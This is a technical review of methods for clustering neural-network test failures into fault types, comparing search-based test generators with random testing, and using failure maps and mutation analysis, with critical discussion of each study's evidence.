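If the images in a cluster fail for the same reason, training the network on some of them should help it classify many of the others correctly. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this on the ten largest clusters from each of their two CIFAR-10 networks. For each cluster, they retrained the network on its original training set plus a random 85% of the cluster, and measured its accuracy on the remaining 15%. They repeated this five times with new random splits and averaged the results. They also tested each retrained network on the other clusters.

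Before retraining, accuracy on every cluster was zero because the clusters contain only failures. After retraining on one cluster, the ConvNet correctly classified 66.64% of that cluster's held-out images, with averages between 55% and 80% for individual clusters, and 27.74% of the images in other clusters. For ResNet20, the figures were 69% and 29.80%. The researchers conclude that images in the same cluster tend to fail because of the same fault, and images in different clusters because of different faults.

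These gains look larger than they are because they start from zero. Two networks trained on the same data usually misclassify slightly different images, so some of the failures would probably have disappeared after any retraining. The experiment did not include a control network retrained without images from the cluster, so we can't tell how many would have.

The gains on other clusters give a rough idea of this background effect. For the ConvNet, they range from 27.06% to 28.60%, whichever cluster the researchers added to the training data. If the gains came from causes that particular clusters share, adding some clusters should help much more than adding others. The similar figures look more like an effect of retraining itself, although averaging over many clusters would also smooth out differences. Aghababaeyan and colleagues instead explain the gains by saying that correcting one fault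 may partly correct related faults. They add that they never expected the clustering to be perfect. Under either explanation, the evidence for separate faults is the gap between the two accuracies, about 39 percentage points for both networks.

Some of the held-out images may not have been new to the network either. About 41% of the ConvNet's failures and 61% of ResNet20's come from the training set, and the researchers reused that whole set for retraining. The network would therefore still have been retrained on any training image in the held-out 15%. This would raise accuracy on both the tested cluster and the others, so it probably does not explain the gap between them.

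The class labels are a more serious problem, because they may explain part of the gap. Suppose a cluster consists mostly of cats that the network misclassified as dogs. Retraining adds dozens of these images with the label "cat", which may make the network more likely to choose "cat" whenever the two classes score similarly. It would then classify the held-out cats correctly even if some had failed because of poor light and others because of an unusual pose. Failures in most other clusters involve different classes and would benefit less. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to retrain the network on the same number of images from other clusters, all of them cats misclassified as dogs, and show that this corrected fewer of the held-out images.

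This comparison is more important because there are about as many clusters as pairs of true and predicted class, or up to twice as many. Ten classes allow 90 such pairs, and each of the six networks has between 85 and 187 clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues criticise a concurrent method because it counts these pairs as fault types and its developers had not validated the count. But their own experiment does not show that clusters predict the effect of retraining better than pairs do.

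How strongly the labels affect the clusters depends on the labels' scale, which the researchers do not state. The VGG-16 features lie between 0 and 1. If the class numbers run from 0 to 9 without rescaling, a difference of five between two images' class numbers adds 25 to their squared distance, as much as a difference of 0.22 in every one of the 512 image features. Class 0 would also lie closer to class 1 than to class 9, although the order of the classes in CIFAR-10 has no meaning. With rescaling, the labels would have very little effect on the clusters.

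HDBSCAN left between 3% and 9% of the test failures outside every cluster, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues removed these isolated failures from all later experiments, including the retraining test. They argue that this is acceptable because testers care most about the faults that cause the most failures, and because the number of clusters can then serve as a minimum for the number of faults. However, removing scattered failures biases any assessment of whether failures concentrate or scatter. A generator that found only isolated failures would score zero on cluster coverage, even if it had exposed many unrelated weaknesses.

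Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe the retraining results as only indirect support. They also point out that if the clusters are poor estimates of the faults, correlations between diversity and faults will look weaker than they are.

### Failures with planted causes

Attaoui and colleagues had no known faults to work with, so they caused failures themselves. They used six networks for cars, which detect the direction of a driver's gaze, closed eyes, head pose, unattended children on the rear seats, the right steering angle and the positions of other cars. They took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them so that it failed. For example, they drew a mask, a hand or sunglasses over a face, blurred or darkened the image, or put an unfamiliar object such as a washing machine on the rear seat. They used nine kinds of alteration, with four to eight for each network, which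 makes 29 planted causes if the same alteration counts separately for each network. They used the same number of images for each cause and mixed in some of the network's ordinary failures.

They then clustered the failures in 99 ways, combining eleven sources of features with three options for reducing dimensions (UMAP, principal component analysis or none) and three clustering algorithms (DBSCAN, HDBSCAN and K-means). K-means divides the points among a given number of centres. Eight of the feature sources were general image classifiers such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with or without fine-tuning (further training on images from the task at hand). The other three were HUDD's heatmaps, heatmaps of the input image, and the short numerical descriptions that an autoencoder learns by compressing and reconstructing images.

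The researchers scored each combination on purity and coverage. The purity of a cluster C is the largest share of its images that have the same planted cause f:

P(C) = max over f of |C_f| / |C|

If a cluster contains nine blurred images and one dark one, its purity is 0.9. A planted cause counts as covered if it accounts for at least 90% of the images in some cluster. Unlike cluster coverage, this measure counts the known causes that the clusters capture.

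Their recommended combination of VGG-16 without fine-tuning, UMAP and DBSCAN had an average purity of 94.3% and coverage of 96.7%, which is direct evidence that clustering by appearance can separate failures by cause. Replacing DBSCAN with HDBSCAN gives the combination closest to that of Aghababaeyan and colleagues. It did not exceed 90% on either measure, although their version also includes class labels and much more tuning.

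However, the planted causes suit this kind of clustering, because blur, noise and darkness change the whole picture and a general image classifier responds to such changes. Combinations based on heatmaps or autoencoders did worse, with a median purity of 65% against 80% for the general classifiers without fine-tuning. Attaoui and colleagues think that heatmaps miss causes that affect every pixel, because a heatmap records which parts of an image influenced the network's output. HUDD would put two blurred faces in different clusters if the mouth mattered most in one and the eyes in the other, even though blur caused both failures.

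Purity and coverage also do nothing to penalise a method that splits one cause into many clusters. A cluster with two images of the same cause has perfect purity and is enough to cover it. Attaoui and colleagues therefore also counted the clusters that captured planted causes:

| Features, reduction and algorithm | Average purity | Clusters | Causes covered, of 29 | Clusters per covered cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
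| VGG-16, none, K-means | 93.2% | 19 | 17 | 1.1 |
| VGG-16, UMAP, K-means | 91.0% | 24 | 20 | 1.2 |
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 174 | 28 | 6.2 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 161 | 29 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-50, none, HDBSCAN | 93.8% | 284 | 24 | 11.8 |

The recommended combination produced about six clusters for every cause it captured. For the head-pose network, it produced 77 clusters for eight causes. K-means came close to one cluster per cause but missed roughly a third or more of the causes. Attaoui and colleagues consider the extra clusters a minor drawback because an engineer can play a cluster's images as a short animation and quickly recognise the cause. They estimate that checking 174 clusters this way would still save 91% of the work of looking at every image.

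For a comparison of generators, the extra clusters are a much bigger problem. If blur produces six clusters and darkness produces one, a generator that finds only varied blurred images scores six times as high on cluster coverage as one that finds only dark images. The result also casts doubt on using the number of clusters as a minimum for the number of faults. If six clusters per cause were typical, the 85 to 187 clusters of Aghababaeyan and colleagues would correspond to about 14 to 31 causes. That conversion is speculative, since they used different networks and settings, but it shows how far the number of clusters could be from the number of faults.

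Clustering can easily miss rare causes of failure. Attaoui and colleagues made 60 further sets of failures in which some causes were more common than others. The recommended combination covered every cause that accounted for more than 18% of the failures in its set, but 85% of the rarer ones. K-means on ResNet-50 features reduced with UMAP covered 34% of the rarer causes. No method did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failures. DBSCAN tends to treat a handful of similar images as noise or merge them into a neighbouring cluster. If a generator finds a new weakness only a few times among a thousand failures, the analyst may never see it as a separate cluster.

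### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Planted causes differ from the weaknesses a network acquires in training, so Attaoui and colleagues also clustered ordinary failures of three networks whose test images came from a simulator. They assumed that a network fails when a simulator setting is close to a difficult value, and they counted each such value as one presumed cause. For instance, the gaze network sorts gaze directions into eight classes, and an eye that looks almost exactly along the border between two classes is hard to classify.

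Here HUDD's heatmaps, with UMAP and DBSCAN, gave the highest purity, 92% against 87% for the recommended combination, but the recommended combination had better coverage, 100% against 91%. The network's own neurons thus seem more useful for grouping failures caused by its own weaknesses than failures caused by blur and noise, which fits the idea behind HUDD.

A baseline for these percentages is the purity obtained by putting all of a network's failures in one cluster. For the network that detects closed eyes, this would be 98.6%, because 279 of its 283 failures have the same presumed cause, an unrealistic position of the pupil. It would be about 50% for the head-pose network and about 16% for the gaze network. The average over the three networks is 55%.

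The coverage figures also use a looser standard than those for planted causes, because a cluster counts as covering its most frequent presumed cause without having to meet the 90% requirement. An image can also have several presumed causes, such as an eye that is half closed and looking along a border. The researchers could not be sure which of these causes, if any, made the network fail.

### Clusters of generated inputs

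All these experiments used collected or altered test images, whereas a test generator produces failures differently, often many from the same seed. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) clustered such failures in *GIST*. They wanted to reuse test inputs generated for one network on another, and they needed fault types to judge how many of the second network's weaknesses those inputs would reveal.

They followed the procedure of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, but the main change was to take features from the network under test instead of VGG-16. They argue that fault types should reflect the network that fails, and text has no standard feature extractor comparable to VGG-16. They used three generators. One makes small pixel changes to CIFAR-10 photographs. Another uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces images from random numbers, and changes features of the image rather than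 single pixels. The third replaces words in film reviews while trying to preserve their meaning.

Silhouette and DBCV scores lay between about 0.4 and 0.8, and the GAN images had the lowest. Tambon and colleagues attribute this to the larger differences between GAN images, which also differ from the photographs on which the network was trained. They then repeated the retraining test with 85% of a cluster, on the five largest clusters of two networks per generator. Averaged over the five clusters, the accuracies after retraining were:

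| Generator | Network | Held-out part of the same cluster | Other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | DenseNet | 86% | 9% |
| Pixel changes | VGG-19 | 66% | 10% |
| GAN images | PreResNet | 51% | 7% |
| GAN images | VGG-16 | 57% | 9% |
| Word changes | RoBERTa | 95% | 33% |
| Word changes | DistilBERT | 91% | 40% |

The gap is wide in every row, and Tambon and colleagues take this to confirm that the clusters represent fault types. For the photographs with pixel changes, the gap is larger than any average Aghababaeyan and colleagues reported. For the GAN images, accuracy on the held-out part varied widely around the average, from 33% to 94% between clusters of the same network.

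Near-copies could account for some of the success of retraining. Each generator started from the same seeds for every network on a given task, and the researchers pooled the inputs made for different networks before clustering them. A cluster could therefore contain many slightly different versions of one photograph, with some in the 85% used for retraining and others in the 15% held out. A network that had learned the first group would probably recognise the second, even if the failures in the cluster did not share a cause. This applies most to the pixel changes, which the researchers kept small so that each image stayed close to its seed. Splitting the clusters by seed, so that all versions of a photograph were either used for retraining or held out, would test this.

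Tambon and colleagues say that retraining on one cluster might also help another because of shared seeds. They also did not expect clean separation, since an input may have several faults at once. For the reviews, they suggest that accuracy on other clusters is high because there are only two classes, positive and negative, so whenever retraining changes a wrong answer, the new answer is right.

### Naming what a cluster has in common

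To repair a network, an engineer has to be able to name a cluster's cause. Attaoui and colleagues report that in an earlier user study of SAFE, people could correctly identify the cause from five random images in a cluster. This supports using clusters for inspection, but people may judge subtler causes less consistently. The same researchers planted causes partly because readers might disagree about whether, for example, an image was too dark.

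People may also name only part of the cause. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, give the example of a cluster of faces turned to the left. An engineer may notice the turned heads but overlook that the network fails only when the light also comes from a certain angle. The images may also share a feature unrelated to the failures, such as blue eyes.

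SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs) generates new images to find the cause of the failures in a cluster. It starts from HUDD's clusters and uses a simulator with adjustable settings, such as head angle and light direction. A search algorithm varies the settings to produce images that belong to a given cluster but otherwise differ as much as possible, which makes accidental similarities less likely. Further searches produce images in the cluster on which the network fails, and similar images on which it succeeds. A rule-learning algorithm then compares the failing and passing images and derives a condition on the settings, for example that the head is turned by more than 60 degrees and the light angle is above 45 degrees.

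Such a condition is a stronger test of a cluster than visual similarity because it predicts where the network will fail on new images. Fahmy and colleagues tried SEDE on networks that classify head poses and locate points on a face. In the regions the conditions described, accuracy fell by as much as 80%, and retraining on new images from these regions improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. These are the best results, not averages, so they show that some clusters correspond to real weaknesses but not how many do.

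SEDE can only express causes that correspond to the simulator's settings. Attaoui and colleagues ran into this limit when they assigned presumed causes to the failures of their simulator-based networks. For example, a shadow may change how the shape of a nose appears to the network, but the simulator had no setting for that shadow. It resulted from the combination of the light's direction, the light's intensity and the head's position.

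## Theory and exhaustive testing where the whole failure region is known

Clustering sorts the failures a generator found but doesn't show how much it missed. If a system has only a few adjustable inputs, researchers can run it on a fine grid of inputs and use the failing ones as an approximate map of the whole failure region. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) made such maps for an automated parking system and a digit classifier. They compared each map with the failures found by three search algorithms and by random testing. None of the search algorithms covered the failure region better than random testing.

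### Searching for the best trade-offs

In the parking test, a simulated car drives itself to a free space while a pedestrian, at first hidden behind an object, crosses its path. The tester chooses three inputs: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts walking. Each simulation produces two scores, or objectives, for how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast the car was moving at that moment. A test fails if the car was both too close and too fast.

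Often no single test is the worst on both objectives. Suppose the car comes within 0.2 metres at 1 metre per second in test A, within 0.5 metres at 2.5 metres per second in test B, and within 0.6 metres at 2 metres per second in test C. Test B dominates test C because the car was closer and faster. Neither A nor B dominates the other. An input is Pareto-optimal if no other input dominates it. All such inputs form the Pareto set, and their pairs of scores form the Pareto front.

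NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, searches for this front. It starts with a population of inputs, creates new ones by combining and altering them, and ranks old and new together. Inputs that no other input dominates come first, followed by those that only the first group dominates, and so on. The best-ranked inputs make up the next generation. If there is room for only part of a group, NSGA-II keeps the inputs whose scores differ most from those of their neighbours. This rule spreads out the scores but not necessarily the inputs. In the example, NSGA-II would select A and B before C, even if C is a quite different kind of failure.

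OMOPSO, the other standard algorithm in the study, moves a swarm of inputs through the input space and steers each one towards good trade-offs the swarm has found.

### The dimension argument

Sorokin and colleagues argue that no search of this type can be relied on to cover a failure region well, whichever algorithm it uses. They make two assumptions:

- The search optimises several numerical objectives at once and compares inputs by Pareto dominance.
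- The oracle decides from the objectives whether a test fails, and the failing combinations of scores include a region with as many dimensions as there are objectives.

The parking oracle meets the second assumption, because "too close and too fast" describes an area in the plane of distance and speed. For any given distance, only the highest speed can be Pareto-optimal, so the Pareto front is at most a curve and cannot fill that area. With m objectives, the front has at most m − 1 dimensions, while the set of failing scores has m.

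The researchers then apply the same reasoning to the inputs. If the system has n inputs, the failure region has n dimensions, and they conclude that the Pareto set has at most n − 1. They require that no input or objective is redundant, but this doesn't guarantee the conclusion. For example, a search could minimise max(0, x − 0.5) and max(0, y − 0.5), where the inputs x and y are between 0 and 1 and a test fails if both scores are below 0.2. Both inputs and both objectives matter, and the failing scores fill a square. However, every input with x and y no higher than 0.5 scores 0 on both objectives and is therefore Pareto-optimal. These inputs fill an area of 0.25, about half of the failure region's 0.49.

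The argument therefore applies only to objectives without such flat areas, but real objectives can have them. Sorokin and Kerscher (2024), in *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, tested the same kind of parking system with a distance score that is 1 for every collision. This particular flat area probably makes the Pareto set smaller, because collisions still differ in speed score and the fastest collision dominates all slower ones.

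A low dimension also does not by itself mean poor coverage. Any finite list of tests, including one produced by random testing, consists of separate points and so has dimension zero. Coverage depends on how far the rest of the failure region lies from the nearest test. A curve along the middle of a narrow strip passes close to every point in the strip, but a curve along one edge of a broad region is far from the opposite edge. Pareto-optimal tests have extreme scores, so they may well lie near an edge, but the dimension argument does not establish this. A search also runs many tests before it converges, and some of them fail. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the search covers the region.

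### Coverage Inverted Distance

To measure coverage, Sorokin and colleagues divide the range of each input into equal steps, run the system on every combination and keep the combinations that fail. They then compute the average distance from each of these failures to the nearest failure that the search found:

CID(A, Z) = (1 / |Z|) · Σ d(z, A)

Z is the set of failing grid inputs, A is the set of failures the search found, and d(z, A) is the straight-line distance from a grid input z to the nearest member of A. A lower score is better, and zero means the search found every failing input on the grid.

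Suppose the failing inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. If a search finds 1 and 2, the distances from each failing input to the nearest one found are 0, 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8, which average 3.6. If it finds 3 and 8, the average is 1.2, because no failing input is more than two steps from one of them. If it finds all the numbers from 1 to 5, the average is 1.5, so these five failures cover the range less well than 3 and 8 do.

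An additional failure can lower the measure's score but never raise it, so a search that finds more failures has an advantage. Sorokin and colleagues describe the measure as independent of the number of failures found, which is true only in that the formula does not divide by that number. In their experiments, NSGA-II usually found more failures than random testing, which makes the better scores of random testing more convincing.

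Coverage Inverted Distance gives every failing grid input the same weight, so a small failure region has little effect on the average. If 95 failing inputs lie in a region that the search covers perfectly and the other five lie 2 units away from it, missing those five adds only 0.1 to the score, even though they might be the only signs of a separate weakness. The distances also depend on the units. In the parking test, the walking time spans 5 seconds and the pedestrian's speed spans only 1.5 metres per second, so without rescaling, the walking time would influence the score more.

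The grid may miss failure regions smaller than its steps. Sorokin and colleagues prove that if the grid has at least one point in every separate failure region, the error in the score shrinks in proportion to the distance between neighbouring points. They acknowledge that they can't verify this condition for their own grids.

### Three searches against random testing

For the parking system, the researchers used 25 values of each input, which required 15,625 simulations. They defined three oracles based on the car's speed and a closeness score, where 1 means a collision. The loosest counts a test as a failure if the score is above 0.7 and the car is moving faster than 1 metre per second. The other two require a speed above 2 metres per second, with a score above 0.8 for one and above 0.9 for the other.

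They ran each method ten times, with 2,000 simulations per run. Besides NSGA-II and OMOPSO, they tried a diversified NSGA-II with two additions from the generator DeepJanus. One is a further objective that rewards distance from earlier tests in an archive. The other replaces the most dominated inputs in each generation with random ones. For every method, they counted failures from the whole run, not just the last generation. This helps the searches because it includes failures found before they converged. The researchers had also tuned the searches' settings in preliminary runs.

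The average Coverage Inverted Distance in the parking test was:

| Oracle | Failing grid inputs | Random testing | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 558 (3.6%) | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 90 (0.6%) | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strict | 62 (0.4%) | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random testing has the lowest score in every row, although it found far fewer failures than NSGA-II. In one run with the loose oracle, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random testing found 89. Plots of the inputs show that the 429 failures lay close together, while the 89 were spread over much more of the failure region. The diversified search found 137 failures, which were still in groups. In one run with the strict oracle, NSGA-II found 111 failures, the diversified search found 69, random testing found 10 and OMOPSO found 5.

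Random testing's advantage over NSGA-II was statistically significant with the loose and medium oracles, but not with the strict one (p = 0.08). Its advantage over the diversified version was significant only with the loose oracle. Its advantage over OMOPSO was significant with all three, though only just with the strict one (p = 0.049).

The digit experiment started from 20 images of the digit 5 that the classifier classified correctly. The searches altered these digits as DeepJanus does, by moving points on their curves. One objective was DeepJanus's margin, which is negative when the classifier misclassifies a digit. The other was the average brightness of the pixels in the digit, since faint digits should be harder to classify. A test counted as a failure if its margin was below −0.5, −0.7 or −0.95, depending on the oracle, so the classifier had to be confidently wrong. Each run had 1,000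 tests.

Here random testing was significantly better than all three searches with every oracle. A randomly chosen run of NSGA-II scores better than a randomly chosen run of random testing only about 2% of the time. The figure is also about 2% for OMOPSO, and it is 7% to 8% for the diversified version of NSGA-II.

Diversification narrowed the gap in coverage between NSGA-II and random testing by an average of 60.6% for parking and 43.7% for digits, or 52.1% overall. For the parking oracles, ordered from loose to strict, the scores in the table correspond to reductions of about 49%, 57% and 75%. Sorokin and colleagues tested the two additions together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Some of the improvement may have come from adding random inputs, which makes the search more like random testing.

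The researchers repeated the parking comparison with coarser grids and with another way of spacing the points, to check that the results did not depend on one grid. Random testing had the lowest average in all 15 combinations of reference set and oracle. But the coarsest sets are a weak check for the strict oracle, because if 0.4% of inputs fail, a set of 1,000 contains only about four failures.

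Sorokin and colleagues credit the searches with a different strength, finding a first failure sooner. With the loose oracle, NSGA-II found one after 1.5 iterations on average and random testing after 5. These numbers are hard to interpret because random testing has no generations. When 3.6% of inputs fail, random testing should need about 28 tests on average to find a failure, fewer than the 40 in one NSGA-II generation. NSGA-II also found many more failures in the same number of tests, which is stronger evidence of its efficiency.

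### Common failures, rare failures and more inputs

Random testing covers a failure region well only if enough of its tests land there. In the digit experiment, 18% to 27% of the grid inputs failed, so 1,000 random tests would produce roughly 180 to 270 failures. In the parking test with the strict oracle, random testing found only about ten failures, and its lead over NSGA-II was no longer significant. The gap between their average scores was around 0.16 with all three oracles, but the scores varied much more between runs when failures were rare.

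The study does not include a system with even rarer failures. If one input in 10,000 failed, 2,000 random tests would find no failures in about 82% of runs. A guided search that found even one cluster of failures would be more useful. The results therefore support random testing for covering a failure region when failures are fairly common, but they do not show that it would do better on a system that rarely fails.

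This kind of check is practical only for systems with few inputs. The paper gives two running times for the parking grid, 43 hours and 86.8 hours. At the slower rate, a fourth input with 25 values would extend the work to about 90 days, and a fifth of the same size to more than six years. Sorokin and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator with a fast approximate model, or testing the search on mathematical functions whose failure regions are quick to map. An approximate model would make larger maps possible, but its errors would carry over into the map.

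Another weakness of the digit results is that the map may include images that no longer show a 5. The researchers limited how far the points could move, but they did not have people check the failing images. A quarter of the altered images badly fooled an accurate classifier, which is surprising, and some of them may have turned into another digit. Random testing would get credit for covering those images too. The brightness objective may also have put the searches at a disadvantage, since it drew them towards faint digits although the oracle ignored brightness.

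Covering more of the failing inputs also does not necessarily reveal more faults, since a broad failure region may have a single cause. Sorokin and colleagues wanted varied failures to help engineers find causes, but did not investigate the causes in either system. It is therefore unknown how many faults NSGA-II missed by leaving much of the region uncovered.

### Fronts and failure regions in later studies

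Later studies, mostly done for other purposes, provide evidence on parts of the dimension argument. *Zoom, Don't Wander* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2026) examined 114 optimisation tasks, most of them from software engineering, such as choosing a database's settings. Every candidate's scores were already known, so the true Pareto front was known too. About 0.6% of candidates were Pareto-optimal, and in 85% of the tasks these lay close together in the input space. This supports the step from scores to inputs that the dimension argument leaves open, although the tasks did not involve failures of neural networks.

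Ganguly and Menzies conclude that a search with a small budget should concentrate on a promising area instead of exploring widely, which seems to contradict the parking study. They wanted one good solution, and concentrating the search helps to find one. A tester who wants to know everywhere a system fails needs to explore widely. They also report that random sampling did at least as well as NSGA-II in 71% of tasks when each method had 200 evaluations. Most of these results were ties, and NSGA-II won 33 tasks while random sampling won 14.

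A Pareto set can be spread out. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tested models for images, text and code on all 1,296 combinations of four distortions at six levels each. They looked for the combinations that harmed performance most while changing the inputs least. Between 12 and 30 combinations were Pareto-optimal, depending on the task and the similarity measure. For the image classifier, the 27 Pareto-optimal combinations included single distortions as well as combinations of all four. Another similarity measure also gave 27, but the number with exactly three distortions rose from 4 to 14. The choice of objectives can therefore change which failures a search is directed towards, even if the system and the inputs stay the same.

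In the *TESTNAV* experiments, NSGA-II found the Pareto front earlier than random search in all eight comparisons. NSGA-II was designed to find this front, so the result is compatible with its poor coverage of the failure region in the parking test.

*FairTest* (2026), which tests groups of learning agents for unfair behaviour, is a possible counterexample. In a predator-and-prey game, using Pareto dominance to select which candidates to run increased both the number of failures and their coverage. However, the study compared two versions of the same guided search, so it does not show that either would cover more than random testing. Finding more failures could also have raised the coverage by itself.

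### Searches that look for regions

One possible remedy for a search that converges on the best trade-offs is to have it learn where failures occur and then sample that whole area. Sorokin and Kerscher tried this with NSGA-II-SVM. After a few generations of NSGA-II, the method trains a support vector machine, a model that learns a curved boundary between failing and passing inputs. It then tests 30 random inputs from the area where the model predicts failures. The best inputs so far form the starting population for another round of NSGA-II, and the cycle repeats. An earlier method, NSGA-II-DT, instead uses a decision tree, which can only divide the input space into boxes, and these may include large areas without failures.

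On the parking system, with at least 1,000 simulations per run, NSGA-II-SVM found 93 distinct failures on average, compared with 69 for NSGA-II-DT and 28 for random testing. Sorokin and Kerscher counted two failures as distinct if their distance and speed scores fell into different cells of a 50-by-50 grid. Because the grid divides scores rather than inputs, the count can treat failures from opposite ends of the input space as one and nearly identical inputs as two. They did not measure Coverage Inverted Distance, so it remains unknown whether NSGA-II-SVM covers the failure region better than random testing. Sampling the whole predicted area should help, but each new round of NSGA-II starts from the best trade-offs and may lead the search back to them.

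*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) also uses a model to predict where failures lie, and chooses new tests partly to learn about unexplored regions. In an artificial task with two inputs and two rare failure regions, the method found both regions within 40 tests. On a simulated four-legged robot, the failures it found were more widely spread than those of a competing method, which kept returning to the area around its early failures. The artificial task is more informative because the researchers knew in advance how many failure regions existed. However, finding two regions in two dimensions is much easier than the problems most test generators face.

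When the whole failure region isn't known, test generators have to be compared with random testing by the clusters of failures they find. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues did this for language-model applications. Their diversified search and random sampling both had an average cluster coverage of 78%, but the diversified search found more failures.

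## Seeded faults and mapped input spaces: whether failures concentrate or scatter

Sorokin and colleagues tested the parking system on a complete grid. Nobody can do this for photographs or speech, so researchers study the layout of those failures indirectly. Some plant a fault in a network and see which parts of a dataset reveal it. Others take inputs that a network handles correctly and search closely around each one. The planted faults suggest that failures concentrate to some degree, whereas the searches find failures near almost any input.

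Part of this disagreement is about words, because "failures concentrate" can mean three things:

- The failures caused by one fault lie close together.
- A network has only a few faults.
- A test generator reaches only a few failure regions.

Few faults, compact failure regions and closely grouped test failures can each occur without the others. A network whose only fault is misreading faint images has failures scattered across all ten digits. A network with hundreds of faults may have a small, compact failure region for each. In the parking test, the failures NSGA-II found were close together because of how it searched, although the system failed over a much wider area.

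### A map made without the network

*TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) computes an embedding of every input in a dataset, clusters the embeddings and treats each cluster as a region of a map. The map depends only on the data, not on the network under test, so testers can reuse it for any network that performs the same task.

For clustering algorithms that need the number of clusters in advance, TopoMap starts with one cluster per class, or ten for MNIST. It labels each cluster with its most common digit and measures how often that label is right for the cluster's test images. It then tries 20 clusters, 30 and so on, and stops when each extra cluster adds less than about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. This procedure gave 90 clusters for MNIST.

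To choose between embeddings and clustering algorithms, TopoMap trains a new neural network to predict the cluster of each raw input. For two clusters A and B, its score is equivalent to

acc(A, B) = ½ · (n_AA / |A| + n_BB / |B|)

Here n_AA is the number of test inputs from A that the network assigns to A, and |A| is the number of test inputs from A that it assigns to either A or B. n_BB and |B| are defined the same way for B. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. TopoMap compares maps by their lowest-scoring pair of clusters and keeps the map where that score is highest.

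De Vita and colleagues mapped six datasets: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, recordings of five politicians, Reuters news articles, road images labelled with steering angles, and computer-generated eyes labelled with gaze direction. The hardest pair scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on four of them, 0.68 on the news articles, and 0.44 on the recordings, which is worse than guessing.

A high score is weaker evidence of separate groups than it seems. The chosen maps for MNIST and CIFAR-10 combine a linear embedding with K-means, which would divide even a uniform cloud of points into cells with flat borders. A neural network can learn these borders even if there are no gaps between the cells. The Silhouette scores of the two maps are only 0.065 and 0.023, so many images lie about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own.

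De Vita and colleagues also asked people to tell the clusters apart. Participants saw 15 examples from each of two clusters and then sorted new images between them. Over 30 pairs of MNIST clusters, people's accuracy correlated well with the network's (0.74). Most participants relied on the digit itself, its boldness or its slant. For CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.35, which was not quite statistically significant, and how difficult people found a pair was almost unrelated to the network's accuracy. The photographs are so small that people had trouble seeing what was in them.

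### Planting faults in the training

Mutation analysis measures how well tests detect deliberately introduced faults. In ordinary software, a tester changes one detail in a copy of the program, such as replacing > with ≥, and checks whether any test gives a different result. The altered copy is called a mutant, and tests that detect the change "kill" it.

DeepCrime, the tool that De Vita and colleagues used, makes mutants of neural networks by changing how they are trained. For example, it can give some training images wrong labels, remove part of the training data, change the learning rate or make two output classes overlap. Seventeen of these types of change applied to at least one of the six datasets, many at several strengths.

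Training involves chance, so two networks trained in the same way still differ a little. De Vita and colleagues therefore trained each original and each mutant 20 times. A set of test inputs exposes a mutant if the accuracies of the original and mutant copies differ significantly, and by at least a moderate amount compared with the usual variation between copies. For steering and gaze, where the networks output angles rather than classes, they compared squared errors instead.

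They then looked for the inputs responsible. An input is a contributor if the mutant copies get it wrong more often than the original copies do. For each mutant, they ranked the clusters of the map by their share of contributors and added one cluster after another until the combined set exposed the mutant. Finally, they checked whether the same number of randomly drawn test inputs also exposed it.

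### How few clusters expose a mutant

On average, the clusters needed to expose a mutant held 9% of the test inputs. Random samples of the same size exposed the mutants 65% of the time. The averages for each dataset were:

| Dataset | Clusters in the map | Test inputs needed | Contributors in chosen clusters | Contributors in random sample | Mutants exposed by random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
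| MNIST digits | 90 | 2.5% | 25% | 9% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 40 | 5.0% | 57% | 48% | 74% |
| Speech | 40 | 3.6% | 57% | 23% | 49% |
| News articles | 138 | 10.1% | 68% | 24% | 41% |
| Steering | 9 | 30.3% | 22% | 17% | 88% |
| Gaze | 27 | 4.0% | 81% | 68% | 99% |

For digits, photographs, speech and gaze, exposing a mutant took the equivalent of one or two average-sized clusters of inputs. Steering took about three of its nine clusters, and some mutants, including those with a changed learning rate, took more than half of all inputs. The average for news articles is high because one kind of change, noise in the training data, took 99.5% of the articles to expose. The other kinds averaged about 3%, and several needed only two to five articles.

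De Vita and colleagues report that the chosen clusters expose a mutant with a probability of 100%, but their procedure guarantees this. It includes only mutants that the whole test set exposes, and it adds clusters until the mutant is exposed. It also ranks the clusters by the mutant's own errors, while the random sample is drawn without that knowledge. The 35-point gap between the chosen clusters and the random sample is therefore partly due to choosing the clusters after seeing the errors.

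A fairer baseline would split the test set into random groups and also rank those by their share of contributors. For the MNIST mutants trained on noisy data, contributors make up about 1.4% of the test images and 7% of the images in the chosen clusters. With 90 random groups of equal size, the best two would reach about 4.5% by luck, so picking the best clusters afterward could explain roughly half of the concentration. For the mutant with two overlapping classes, luck would raise the share from 12% to about 20%, but the chosen clusters reached 97%, so its failures really are concentrated.

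Most of the failures that a planted fault causes still lie outside the chosen clusters. Multiplying the MNIST averages suggests that these clusters contain only 3% to 27% of a mutant's contributors, depending on the kind of change. The share is only about 18% even for the mutant with overlapping classes. This mutant's contributors make up about 12% of the test set, slightly more than the share of a single digit, so it may misread most images of one digit. The map spreads each digit over many clusters, and the procedure stops once it has enough clusters to expose the mutant. Counting clusters full of failures could therefore turn up many for this one planted fault.

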